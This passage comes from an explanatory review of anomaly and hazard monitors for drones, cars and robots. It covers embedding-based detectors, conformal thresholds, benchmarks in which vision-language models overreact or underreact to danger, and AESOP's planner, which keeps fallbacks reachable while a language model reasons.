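| MPNet embeddings | Correct object list | 69% | 5% | 55% | 11% |
| Mistral embeddings | Correct object list | 95% | 5% | 96% | 19% |
| CLIP embeddings | Image | 86% | 5% | 99% | 57% |
| GPT-4V with chain-of-thought | Image | 89% | 10% | no cache | no cache |

Mistral's 95 per cent is the best detection rate among the monitors that raised few false alarms, but Mistral had an easier task than GPT-4V. Sinha and colleagues had corrected its object lists by removing every false detection and adding any anomaly that the detector OWL-ViT had missed. When Mistral received OWL-ViT's uncorrected lists, its average accuracy fell from 94 to at most 70 per cent, well below the 90 per cent that GPT-4V achieved from the images alone. The researchers present the corrected lists as a proof of concept for a system with a reliable object detector.

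Even with correct lists, MPNet did worse here than on the written scenes. Its accuracy fell as the number of objects in view increased, though it recovered on the few frames with seven or eight. One odd phrase probably changes the embedding of a long list less than that of a short one, and the larger model seems better at preserving the change.

CLIP's result depended on the cache containing the same routes as the test images. The background of a test image then had a close match in the cache, and the anomaly was often the main difference. Once the researchers removed those routes, CLIP flagged 57 per cent of the nominal frames, so its detection rate of 99 per cent means little. Sinha and colleagues explain that CLIP embeddings mix the meaning of an image with its appearance, so an unfamiliar street raises the score even when nothing on it is odd. Near-identical frames may have made this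 worse, since the researchers' formula leaves out one frame at a time rather than a whole drive.

The authors' own figures show a smaller version of the same problem in the text-based detectors, although they write that these detectors do not suffer such drops on new routes. Mistral's false-alarm rate rose from 5 to 19 per cent, presumably because new routes also bring new combinations of objects. Its balanced accuracy fell to 89 per cent, about level with GPT-4V's 90, although Mistral still had the corrected lists and GPT-4V needed no cache.

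The detection rates may also have been counted differently. For the older monitors, they match the 2023 counts of whole anomalies, in which a single alarm was enough for an anomaly to count as detected. For example, the GPT-3 model's 89 per cent is 31 of 35. Sinha and colleagues do not say whether they scored the embeddings the same way.

Ronecker and colleagues, some of whom worked on AESOP, scored their detector frame by frame on scenes from the same collection, including scenes with its strange objects. They used DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, to embed 256 small patches of each image instead of the whole image, and compared each patch with the closest patches in the cache. In a second version, another model first outlined the objects, and the detector compared one averaged embedding per object. Both versions ignored very small flagged areas.

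| Monitor, counted by frame | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Detection rate, stop sign on a billboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch embeddings | 36% | 36% | 4% |
| Object embeddings | 44% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 3% | 12% |

The researchers describe the object version as comparable to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The two had similar F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate, but the object version raised nearly six times as many false alarms. However, the embedding methods also had to mark roughly the right part of the image, which may have lowered their detection rates.

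The patch version was fairly good at finding strange objects, at 57 per cent, but nearly useless for stop signs on billboards. In some frames it flagged the Cybertruck, which was not in the cache, but missed the traffic lights the truck was carrying. Ronecker and colleagues conclude that it responded mainly to visual novelty. A detector that compares small pieces of an image separately is unlikely to detect an odd combination of familiar pieces. The object version was better at this because it could treat the truck and its load as one thing. Even so, the best threshold depended on the type of anomaly, which is not known before a car encounters it.

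### A small test at sea

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) adapts the AESOP detector for an autonomous boat. For each camera image, GPT-4o writes one sentence about the objects and hazards that matter for navigation, and a small OpenAI model embeds the sentence. These descriptions replace the fixed list of phrases that limited OWL-ViT.

The researchers filled the cache with 1,000 ordinary images from a collection of boat photographs. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the leave-one-out scores, so the detector flags any image whose closest match has a similarity below 0.7625. They then tested it on another 100 ordinary images and ten they had edited to show hazards such as a dock on fire, sheets of ice or floating containers. The detector flagged all ten hazards and about 4 per cent of the ordinary images.

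The false-alarm rate is close to the intended 5 per cent, as expected when the test images and the cache come from the same collection. The detection rate is much less certain, because a detector that catches only three quarters of such hazards would still catch all ten about 6 per cent of the time. The edited scenes were also conspicuous, and GPT-4o had instructions to mention hazards, so the sentence the embedding model received about the burning dock probably already contained the word "fire". Christensen and colleagues point out that the test was small and its hazards synthetic.

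The design is much slower than an embedding detector because it first sends every image to GPT-4o over the internet. It handles only one image every one or two seconds. That may be enough for a boat moving at walking pace, but a car would travel a long distance between checks.

### Monitors with statistical guarantees

At two frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent per frame means one false alarm every ten seconds on average. Operators may care more about the share of tasks that finish without a false alarm. Several recent monitors control this per-task rate with conformal prediction, a family of methods that includes the p-value rule above.

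The designers run the robot through normal tasks, keep only the highest anomaly score from each, and set the threshold near the top of these scores. If the next normal task is exchangeable with the earlier ones, the probability of any false alarm during it stays below a chosen limit α. This holds however similar the frames within a task are, because each task contributes only one score. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) proves a bound of this kind for a monitor that checks whether a robot's planned actions stay consistent from one moment to the next.

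*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a two-armed robot that handles cables in a data centre. The paper compared several anomaly scores, all with α at 15 per cent. One score was the distance from the current image's embedding to the nearest embedding from a safe run, much as in AESOP. It classified 66 per cent of the test runs correctly and caught 55 per cent of the failures. Another was the uncertainty of a model that had learned how embeddings normally change from moment to moment. It classified 92 per cent of the runs correctly and caught 95 per cent of the failures.

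The typical failure was a dropped cable. Ward and colleagues think their model did better because it uses the preceding moments, while a nearest-neighbour detector evaluates each moment separately. The test had only seven normal runs and nine failures, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The share of normal runs that passed did not always match the intended 85 per cent. The researchers attribute this mainly to the small number of runs, and add that worn hardware, drifting sensors or a change of operator would weaken the guarantee in long use.

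A narrow comparison makes exchangeability more plausible. The monitor in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) compares a robot's camera image only with images from normal runs of the same task, such as reaching for a door handle. A car on public roads cannot restrict its surroundings in this way.

A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies any limit on false alarms, so such a limit does not ensure that anything is detected. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) offers a guarantee on detection instead, by setting the distance threshold from recordings in which a certain condition holds. With probability at least 1 − α, the monitor then recognises every moment at which the condition holds in a new recording. The guarantee applies to any embedding model, but again only if the old and new recordings are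 exchangeable. It also requires examples of the condition, which are not available for unforeseen anomalies.

Other monitors learn from failures. *SAFE* (2025) covers models that turn images and instructions directly into robot actions. It labels past runs as successes or failures, trains a detector to give each moment a failure score, and sets the alarm threshold by conformal prediction. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on this detector and studies what happens when conditions in use differ from those during calibration, as they did when CLIP failed on new routes. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) describes its error level as approximate because its threshold, like AESOP's, is a plain percentile without the correction for sample size.

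Text embeddings also detect mechanical faults poorly. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues, 2026) tested an AESOP-style detector on 240 runs of a real robotic crane. In 160 of these, something struck the load or cable, or a motor ran slow or stopped. The researchers wrote the crane's joint positions and the operator's commands as text, embedded them, and scored them by Mahalanobis distance. Average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds, was 0.47 with accurate motion tracking and 0.24 with cameras alone, compared with 0.17 for random scores. The researchers' own model, which predicts how the crane should move next, reached 0.93 and 0.77.

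## Can the models tell a dangerous oddity from a harmless one?

AESOP's fast detector flags whatever is unfamiliar, so it may raise an alarm both for a fighter jet and for a plane on a known flight path. A slower language model, the slow reasoner, then has to determine whether the anomaly matters and choose between continuing and a fallback, a prepared safe action such as landing elsewhere.

Sinha and colleagues tested this stage in 2024 on written scenes for their air taxi. Every scene contained an anomaly, and about half were dangerous, judging by the accuracies they report. Choosing a fallback counts here as a detection if the anomaly was dangerous and as a false alarm if it was harmless.

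| Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 52% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 54% | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with chain-of-thought | 82% | 28% | 77% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 6% | 79% |
| GPT-4 with chain-of-thought | 89% | 10% | 90% |

Llama 2, an open model from Meta, did little better than chance at telling dangerous anomalies from harmless ones. GPT-3.5 caught nearly every danger but would also have diverted the aircraft for more than half of the harmless anomalies. GPT-4 with chain-of-thought did best. All three models are from 2023, so these figures are out of date.

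Sinha and colleagues credit chain-of-thought with reducing false alarms, but it did so only for GPT-3.5. GPT-4's false alarm rate rose slightly, from 6 to 10 per cent, though it detected more of the dangerous anomalies. Without written reasoning, it had dismissed about a third of them.

The same test was easier for the warehouse robot. Both GPT models caught all of its dangerous anomalies, which included a smoking lithium battery. GPT-3.5 also flagged 73 per cent of the harmless anomalies, or 52 per cent with chain-of-thought, while GPT-4 flagged none of them. The phrases in both tests already named the anomaly, as in the 2023 run with correct descriptions.

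### Separate labels for odd and dangerous

In *Hazard or Anomaly?*, Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction on 610 images they generated of places such as construction sites and disaster areas. They gave each image two yes-or-no labels, one for hazard and one for anomaly, which produced four classes: 213 safe images, 113 only anomalous, 111 only hazardous and 173 both.

The definition of a hazard follows OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, which treats it as a source of potential physical harm. In the prompt, a scene was hazardous if normal interaction with something in it would realistically cause immediate harm to people or put property in significant danger. A scene was anomalous if something visible clearly violated normal expectations for that place, through its location, arrangement, state or use. The models had to assign the two labels independently.

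Indukuri and colleagues scored each label by F1. For precision P and detection rate R,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is high only when both P and R are high. For the two labels together they used Hamming loss, the share of all labels that are wrong. With N images and two labels each, it is

(wrong hazard labels + wrong anomaly labels) / 2N.

A model that guessed at random would score about 0.5, and a perfect one 0.

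They tested six models on equal numbers of images from the four classes. The best F1 was 0.85 for hazards and 0.74 for anomalies, and most of the better anomaly scores were close to 0.7. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with worked examples in the prompt, had the lowest Hamming loss, 0.23. Hamming loss is the share of labels that are wrong, and each image had two labels, one for hazard and one for anomaly. Gemini's precision and detection rates imply that it got the hazard label wrong on about 16 per cent of the images and the anomaly label wrong on about 31 per cent. Between 31 and 47 per cent of the images therefore had at least one wrong label, depending on how often both errors fell on the same image.

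The paper reports no false-alarm rates, but readers can calculate them because half of the test images were hazardous. Suppose there are n hazardous images and n others. A model with detection rate R and false-alarm rate F flags Rn of the first group and Fn of the second, so its precision is P = R / (R + F). Solving for F gives

F = R(1 − P) / P.

The table applies this formula to the hazard label when the prompt contained worked examples.

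| Model | Detection rate | Precision | False-alarm rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 79% | 75% | 26% |
| Ministral 14B | 83% | 75% | 28% |
| Mistral Large | 80% | 78% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 82% | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 80% | 23% |

Without the examples, Mistral Large caught 94 per cent of the hazards, but its precision of 62 per cent implies that it also flagged 58 per cent of the images that showed no hazard.

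Indukuri and colleagues conclude that the models often mistake oddity for danger, but their tables do not establish this because they omit the share of merely anomalous images that each model classified as hazardous. The calculated false-alarm rates combine equal numbers of these images and safe ones. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of 19 per cent could therefore mean that it flagged 39 per cent of the anomalous images and none of the safe ones, or the reverse. For Mistral Large without examples, the share of anomalous images flagged could be anywhere from 15 to 100 per cent. The claim may well be right, but testing it requires separate rates for anomalous and safe images.

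In another version of the test, the models received a paragraph describing each image instead of the image itself. This didn't help. The best hazard F1 was 0.84 and the best anomaly F1 was 0.71. Indukuri and colleagues had expected an improvement because the models would no longer have to pick the relevant details out of a picture. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the descriptions but was not told their purpose, and the researchers suspect that these neutral paragraphs underemphasized the details that mattered.

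### Harmless scenes that look like emergencies

A year earlier, Choi, Lee and Song (2025), in *Better Safe Than Sorry?*, had studied what they call the overreaction problem. They built VERI, a set of 100 pairs of generated images. In each pair, one image shows an emergency and the other a harmless scene that looks much like it, such as a person in need of resuscitation and a training session on a mannequin. They asked 17 models whether each situation was dangerous or safe.

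The models detected 70 to 100 per cent of the emergencies, but they also labelled 31 to 96 per cent of the harmless scenes as dangerous.

| Model | Emergencies called dangerous | Harmless scenes called dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 (8B) | 80% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72B) | 90% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 54% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3B) | 100% | 96% |

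The right-hand column uses the error counts in the supplement to *Better Safe Than Sorry?* (2026). The main text gives lower rates for the three commercial models, between 38 and 42 per cent, but only the supplement's counts are consistent with the paper's precision and detection rates.

Larger models did not reliably raise fewer false alarms. In the InternVL3 family, the 8-billion-parameter model raised 31, compared with 55 for a smaller version and 50 for a larger one. Results were similar when Choi and colleagues tested four of the models on 25 pairs of real photographs. The precision and detection rates imply that GPT-4o called 11 of the 25 harmless photographs dangerous and Claude 4 Sonnet called 19 dangerous.

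Choi and colleagues attribute at least 88 per cent of each model's false alarms to exaggerated risk in a scene that the model had recognised correctly. One model's false alarm was that a magician holding a playing card in his mouth might cut himself, and another's was that people harvesting carrots had no safety goggles. The remaining errors were visual, such as mistaking ketchup for blood.

All 17 models failed on the same seven harmless images, and Choi and colleagues attribute these failures mostly to vision. The seven include a thunderstorm on a drive-in cinema screen and a flood on a poster. Like the stop sign on the billboard, these dangers are only pictures. However, the distinction between the two kinds of error is not very firm, because the supplement counts no visual errors among the natural disasters.

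A stricter question reduced the false alarms but made the models miss more emergencies. Choi and colleagues also tried changing the score above which an answer counts as "dangerous". They report that false alarms still dominated at the best threshold, but their own figures contradict this. At its best threshold, InternVL3 (8B) had a precision of 78 per cent and a detection rate of 63 per cent, which means about 18 false alarms and 37 missed emergencies per 100 images of each kind. Moving the threshold can therefore remove the bias towards alarm, but the ability to tell the two kinds of image apart remains limited.

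Indukuri and colleagues later ran VERI with their own prompt, counting the answer "anomalous but not hazardous" as safe. Without worked examples, their prompt was significantly more accurate on average than the original question. A model that can label a scene odd but harmless may be less likely to label it dangerous. But the new prompt also defined a hazard, which may explain some or all of the improvement.

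### Why a distant excavator raises the alarm

False alarms could arise because a model fails to detect what makes a scene safe, or because it detects this but gives it too little weight. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, distinguished between these explanations using 355 pairs of construction scenes. Each pair shows the same worker and excavator, with the worker within the machine's reach in one image and well away from it in the other.

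Of two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B classified 74 per cent of the distant scenes as hazardous and InternVL3.5-8B classified all of them as hazardous. Yet both models encoded distance, since a simple classifier trained on their internal activity could tell near scenes from far ones fairly well. They also gave the near scene a higher hazard score than the matching far scene in 79 and 73 per cent of the pairs, respectively.

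Zhou describes the hazard score S of a scene x as

S(x) = b + Δr(x) + ε(x),

where r is 1 if the worker is near and 0 if the worker is far away. The constant b is the average score of the far scenes, Δ is the average rise when the worker moves close, and ε is the variation left over. The model answers "hazard" when S is above zero. If b is already well above zero, most far scenes will trigger an alarm, however strongly the model responds to distance.

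Most of b came from the worker's presence in the picture. When Zhou removed the worker, Qwen's hazard rate fell to 11 per cent. In Qwen, the worker's presence raised the score 2.4 times as much as closeness did, and in InternVL 3.2 times as much. These models had apparently learned to associate a worker and an excavator together with danger, and distance could not outweigh that association.

Zhou reduced Qwen's false-alarm rate from 64 to 42 per cent, without lowering its detection rate, by feeding the model's internal signal of distance into the final decision. Raising the alarm threshold worked less well, and a sharper camera would not correct the problem. Both models are small, and larger ones may weigh distance better.

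### Newer models and moving scenes

Newer models are fairly good at judging physical danger when the scene is described in text. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) based written scenarios on hospital injury reports and asked models which of four injuries was most likely. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92 per cent correct. All the model families did worse at recognising risks in generated videos, with a gap of 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 per cent for GPT-5.

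*PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models would warn of an accident before it happened and stay silent when nothing was wrong. The models watched 481 videos that led to an accident and 259 ordinary ones, in short overlapping windows and without seeing later footage. The prompt told them not to warn if a situation was "merely abnormal". The table shows, for each of six models, the share of driving clips in which it gave at least one warning. In the accident clips, a warning counted only if it came at least a second before the accident.

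| Model | Accident clips with a warning | Ordinary clips with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 14% |

The two columns are almost the same. The models differed greatly in how often they gave warnings, but hardly at all in whether they gave them for the right clips. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because the ordinary driving clips were typically about twice as long, which left more time for a false alarm. The two Gemini models also ran with little or no reasoning, and stronger models have come out since the tests in May 2026.

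Domestic scenes were easier. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a timely warning in 84 per cent of the accident clips from daily life and a false one in 23 per cent of the ordinary clips. Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because danger at home tends to look unusual, as with open flames or a stranger at the door at 2:30 a.m. On the road, a car about to cause a crash looks much like any other car changing lanes. If they are right, the models partly rely on oddity or activity as a sign of danger, which would indirectly support Indukuri and colleagues' claim.

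### Models that react too little

A model that overreacts to one kind of scene may underreact to another. GPT-4o called more than half of VERI's harmless scenes dangerous, but it erred the other way on hand gestures. *SafeGesture* (2026) asked models what a gesture meant for safety in a given situation. GPT-4o recognised the gesture 98 per cent of the time but judged its importance correctly in only 53 per cent of cases, understating the danger in 20 per cent and overstating it in 3 per cent. Qwen2.5-VL had the opposite bias, overstating the danger in 33 per cent of cases and understating it in 2 per cent.

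In driving, *MoRAL* (2026) found that an 8-billion-parameter model not trained for the task chose too mild an action in 60 per cent of cases and recognised 11 per cent of the situations that called for emergency braking. A model trained for the task recognised 48 per cent, but tended to choose too strong an action.

*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on 34,912 recorded frames from robots moving indoors and through crowds. The models had to label each frame safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. No model recognised more than 1.06 per cent of the unsafe frames in any set-up. In one set-up, Qwen correctly labelled 92 per cent of the safe frames but recognised none of the unsafe ones. These figures may overstate the failure, because a model that called an unsafe frame "potentially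 unsafe" would still have given some warning. But Qwen recognised only 31 per cent of the potentially unsafe frames, or 50 per cent when it also received laser-scanner and motion data.

These robots were mostly in danger of coming too close to people or obstacles. Such a scene may not look strange or alarming, and the danger depends on distance and speed. VERI's harmless images, by contrast, contain many things that resemble blood, fire and floods.

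### Scenes on which people disagree

Some of the models' apparent errors may be differences of opinion. The people who labelled Indukuri and colleagues' images agreed less often about anomalies than about hazards, and the models also scored lower on anomalies. An object out of place can seem untidy to one person and risky to another. The annotators were few and not safety experts, and when discussion did not settle a case, the researchers dropped the image.

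Other test designers also removed doubtful cases. Choi and colleagues edited their images until three evaluators agreed on every one. Jindal and colleagues had five people rate each item and discarded those with too little agreement. Zhao and colleagues left out ordinary clips with even a marginal sign of danger. This makes the answers more trustworthy, but it also means the published error rates apply to scenes that people find clear. A vehicle will also meet unclear scenes, where the error rate depends on whose judgement counts as correct.

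Indukuri and colleagues propose collecting many more opinions on each scene and recording the percentage of people who consider it dangerous, such as 30 per cent, instead of a yes or no. AESOP avoids the problem for anomalies by comparing each scene with the robot's own records, but the slow reasoner's assessment of danger must still be checked against human judgement.

### When a false alarm is worth its cost

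Indukuri and colleagues prefer false alarms to missed hazards, and *MoRAL* describes systematic underreaction as the more dangerous pattern. Choi and colleagues worry more about alarm fatigue, in which people stop trusting a system that is often wrong. They think medical triage can justify many false alarms, but a home monitor needs higher precision.

A simple calculation shows what each side is assuming. Let p be the probability that a scene is dangerous, m the cost of missing a danger and f the cost of a false alarm. Raising the alarm has the lower expected cost when pm > (1 − p)f, or

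p > f / (f + m).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should raise the alarm whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 per cent. Most of its alarms could then be false even if its probability estimates were accurate.

The air-taxi results show how the relative harm of misses and false alarms can change the choice of model. For 100 dangerous and 100 harmless anomalies, GPT-4 with chain-of-thought would miss 11 dangers and raise 10 false alarms, while GPT-3.5 without chain-of-thought would miss 3 and raise 54. Avoiding 8 misses is worth 44 more false alarms if a miss is more than 5.5 times as harmful as a false alarm. That seems likely for an aircraft, so the less accurate model could be the better monitor. If harmless anomalies were ten times as common as dangerous ones, a miss would have to be more than 55 times as harmful. An unnecessary emergency landing also carries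 risks, as does a full stop in the middle of a road.

The trade makes sense only if alarms are more likely in dangerous scenes than in harmless ones. An alarm multiplies the odds that a scene is dangerous by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. That ratio is 8.9 for GPT-4 with chain-of-thought in the air-taxi test and 1.8 for GPT-3.5 without it. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the driving clips it is about 1.03, so a warning at some point in a clip barely changes the odds of an accident. Even serious harm from missed dangers cannot justify alarms like these, because random alarms in the same share of clips would catch nearly as many accidents.

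## How can a vehicle stay safe while the model is still thinking?

GPT-4 with chain-of-thought gave the best verdicts in the 2024 air-taxi test, but it took almost 19 seconds on average to reach one. In that time, a drone could fly past its only safe landing site. Sinha and colleagues designed AESOP's planner, the software that chooses the robot's path, to account for this delay. After an alarm, the robot follows a path from which it can still reach every available fallback, and it stays on that path until the slow reasoner answers.

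The table shows how far a vehicle would travel at constant speed during four delays. The 1.5-second delay is the limit Sinha and colleagues assumed in simulation, based on another group's experience with GPT-4. They measured the other three by querying OpenAI's models over the internet.

| Delay | Drone at 2.5 m/s | Car at 40 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s, assumed in simulation | 3.8 m | 27 m |
| 3.1 s, average for GPT-3.5 with chain-of-thought | 7.8 m | 55 m |
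| 4.3 s, allowed for GPT-3.5 in real flights | 11 m | 77 m |
| 18.9 s, average for GPT-4 with chain-of-thought | 47 m | 338 m |

GPT-4's average time was more than twelve times the assumed limit. Most of that time goes into writing out the reasoning. The problem remains with newer models. In *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, Peng, He and colleagues (2026) timed nine models, most of them from 2025, on the simple task of choosing a path from a picture. Median delays ranged from 1.7 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 22 seconds for GPT-5 Nano.

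### A plan with branches

AESOP uses model predictive control, a standard method for steering robots. A model f predicts the robot's next state x (position, speed and so on) from its current state and a command u. At every step, the computer works out the best sequence of commands for the next few seconds, carries out only the first one, and then plans again from the robot's new state.

An ordinary controller of this kind plans one path. AESOP plans a normal path towards the goal and, alongside it, a recovery path to each of several recovery regions, such as an empty field or a parking lot. Call the normal path 0 and the recovery paths 1 to d. The planner looks T steps ahead and allows the slow reasoner K steps to answer, with K smaller than T. In simplified notation, it minimises

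C(x⁰, u⁰),

the cost of the normal path alone (for example, its distance from the goal), subject to these conditions:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| xⁱ at step k+1 = f(xⁱ, uⁱ at step k) | Every path obeys the robot's physics |
| xⁱ at step 0 = current state | Every path starts where the robot is |
| xⁱ ∈ X, uⁱ ∈ U | Every path respects known obstacles and the limits of the motors |
| xⁱ at step T ∈ Rᵢ, for i = 1 to d | Recovery path i ends in recovery region i |
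| uⁱ = u⁰ at step 0 | All paths begin with the same command |
| uⁱ = uʲ for the first K steps, for i, j = 1 to d | The recovery paths stay together until the answer is due |

The planner optimizes only the normal path, so a recovery path can be slow or roundabout as long as it exists. But the normal path has to begin with the same command as the recovery paths, which rules out any command that would leave the robot without a way to recover, no matter how much faster it would make the delivery.

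The last condition allows for the delay. For example, an imaginary drone flies along a straight line at up to 2.5 m/s and can turn round instantly. Landing site A is at 0 metres and site B is at 10 metres. Within 4 seconds of the alarm, the drone has to reach whichever site the model picks. If the model takes 1.5 seconds to answer, the drone has 2.5 seconds left, enough to fly 6.25 metres, so it must be between 3.75 and 6.25 metres when the answer arrives. If the alarm comes while the drone is at 9 metres, it has to fly back towards the middle while it waits.

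A planner that ignored the delay would find both sites within reach at 9 metres and let the drone continue. By the time the answer arrived, the drone would be at 12.75 metres, too far from A to reach it even with a full 4 seconds. A slower model also narrows the choice of sites. If the answer took 3.1 seconds, the drone would have only 0.9 seconds left, and no path could keep both sites within reach if they were more than 4.5 metres apart.

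### From alarm to landing

The algorithm has three phases. In normal flight, the planner picks a set of recovery regions that it can keep within reach, solves the problem above and carries out the first command. Meanwhile the fast detector checks each new scene.

When an alarm begins the waiting phase, the set of regions becomes final and the slow reasoner starts work on the scene that caused the alarm. After k steps of waiting, the planner solves the same problem with K − k and T − k in place of K and T, so the time at which the recovery paths separate and the deadline for reaching a region both stay fixed. The robot still makes what progress it can towards its goal, but it usually has to slow down to keep the regions reachable.

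The last phase starts when the model returns its answer. If the model selects a region, the planner drops the others and steers the robot there in the remaining time. If the model classifies the anomaly as harmless, the robot resumes normal flight.

Sinha and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated delivery drone that averaged about 2.5 m/s. The planner uses 0.1-second steps, plans 4 seconds ahead (T = 40) and allows 1.5 seconds for the model's answer (K = 15). The recovery regions are a grass field and a parking lot.

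| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.5 s | The fast detector flags an unidentified flying object, and the slow reasoner starts |
| 2.5 to 3.8 s | The drone descends and slows on a path that leads to both regions |
| 3.8 s | The model chooses the grass field |
| 4.0 s | The recovery paths would have separated here |
| 6.6 s | Latest time at which the drone reaches the field |

The answer took 13 of the 15 steps allowed. At full speed, the drone would have flown about 3.3 metres in that time. With the average delay the researchers later measured for GPT-3.5, the answer would have arrived at 5.6 seconds, well after the two paths had to separate.

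### What the theorem guarantees

Sinha and colleagues prove, under stated conditions, that a robot that starts with at least one valid recovery path always stays within its limits, avoids the known obstacles, and has at least one recovery region within reach (Theorem 1). If the slow reasoner chooses a region after an alarm, the robot is inside it within T + 1 steps of the alarm and stays there.

The proof reuses the old plan to show that a valid plan at one step guarantees a valid plan at the next. Suppose the last plan ended on the grass field after 40 steps. One step later, the drone can follow the remaining 39 and then spend one more sitting on the grass. This extra step always exists because a recovery region must be control invariant, meaning the robot can remain there indefinitely.

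During normal flight, however, this argument guarantees only one region. Two recovery paths that share their first K steps now will share only K − 1 one step later, and they may not be able to share another. The model could therefore receive a list with only one fallback. In their simulations, the researchers avoided this by having the planner compare combinations of at least two regions at each step, and they report that several regions stayed available. After an alarm fixes the list, the problem disappears because the number of steps the paths must share falls as the wait goes on.

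The theorem assumes that f describes the robot's motion exactly and that the answer arrives within K steps. It does not guarantee that the fast detector or the slow reasoner judges correctly. If the detector fails to flag a burning roof, the drone may land on it without violating the planner's constraints, because X accounts only for the obstacles its designers specified. If the reasoner picks a field full of people, the planner will still fly the drone there.

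### Five hundred simulated emergencies

To measure what the planner adds, Sinha and colleagues simulated 500 flights in which a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random time between 1 and 4 seconds. They gave the drone four landing areas and limited it to 1.5 m/s in each direction. A recovery counted as successful if the drone reached the area the language model had chosen.

| Planner | Recovery paths before the answer | Allows for the delay | Successful recoveries |
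|---|---|---|---|
| Simple controller | No | No | 15% |
| Fallback-safe controller | Yes | No | 23% |
| AESOP | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Keeping recovery paths helped little by itself. In one flight with the fallback-safe controller, the drone had two grass fields within reach when the alarm came, and the model chose one of them. By then the drone had flown on for 1.5 seconds, and its recovery paths led to a rooftop and a parking lot instead. It crash-landed while trying to get back to the grass.

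The theorem guarantees the 100 per cent score when answers stay within the limit, as the simulated ones did, so the result confirms that the software behaves as proved. The other two planners' low scores depend on the speeds and on the landing areas, and both would have done better if those areas had been larger or closer together.

The 23 per cent also comes from using the fallback-safe controller in a way its designers had not intended. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) has the robot carry out its fallback as soon as the monitor raises the alarm, and proves that this keeps the robot within its limits. For the comparison, Sinha and colleagues made the controller wait for a language model first. Without the wait, the robot would presumably have landed safely every time, though not always in the area the model preferred.

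Unlike that older design, AESOP doesn't have to abandon a flight for every harmless anomaly. The 500 flights could not show this advantage because the anomaly was dangerous in all of them.

### Flights with a real drone

The researchers then flew a real drone indoors over a floor scattered with objects such as a bicycle tyre, a football and a drill. The drone had to land on a red box, or as a fallback, land on a blue box or hover in a holding zone. GPT-3.5 with chain-of-thought was the slow reasoner.

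To choose K, they sent the model 500 test queries and set the limit at 4.3 seconds, within which 95 per cent of the answers arrived. To allow for this delay, they also extended the planning horizon from 4 to 10 seconds and capped the drone's speed at 1 m/s. GPT-4's average delay was almost twice the 10-second horizon.

The drone landed normally when nothing was in the way. When another drone was on the red box, the landing drone pulled back, waited and landed on the blue one. When there were drones on both boxes, it also pulled back, then went to the holding zone. The fast detector's earlier data included drones on the ground, so it was responding to their position on the boxes. In another flight, an unfamiliar keyboard on the floor set off the alarm. The drone slowed down, GPT-3.5 correctly classified the keyboard as harmless, and the drone sped up and landed on the red box.

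These flights show that the parts work together on real hardware, but the researchers give no success rate over repeated trials. The motion model left out the cushion of air that forms under a drone close to a surface, and the tracking cameras had a blind spot above the blue box. As a result, the drone made a small jump before it landed on the box.

The fast stage also has a time limit of one control step, or a tenth of a second. On the drone's computer, an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, finding the objects took 0.025 seconds on average, embedding them with the small model MPNet took 0.028 and planning took 0.023, so all three fit within one step. The larger embedding model Mistral had been much better at finding anomalies on simulated roads, but it took 0.32 seconds, more than three steps.

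### When the answer is late

Theorem 1 requires a limit that every answer meets, but only 95 per cent of answers meet this one. No answer came late in the flights, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to how seldom the drone queried the model. If each answer has a 5 per cent chance of being late, the chance of at least one late answer in 14 alarms is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about half.

AESOP as published has no rule for this case and leaves it as an open problem. A simple rule would be to choose a default region in advance and go there when K runs out. All the regions on the list are still within reach then, so the guarantee would hold for the default too.

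Iqbal (2026), in *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning*, does away with the limit on the answer altogether. Iqbal's robot moves through a building while a small language model, Qwen3-4B, interprets a corridor sign or a delivery request. Before it settles down to wait, the robot computes

T_safe = the latest time at which it can switch from its current plan to braking and still keep clear of walls and pedestrians.

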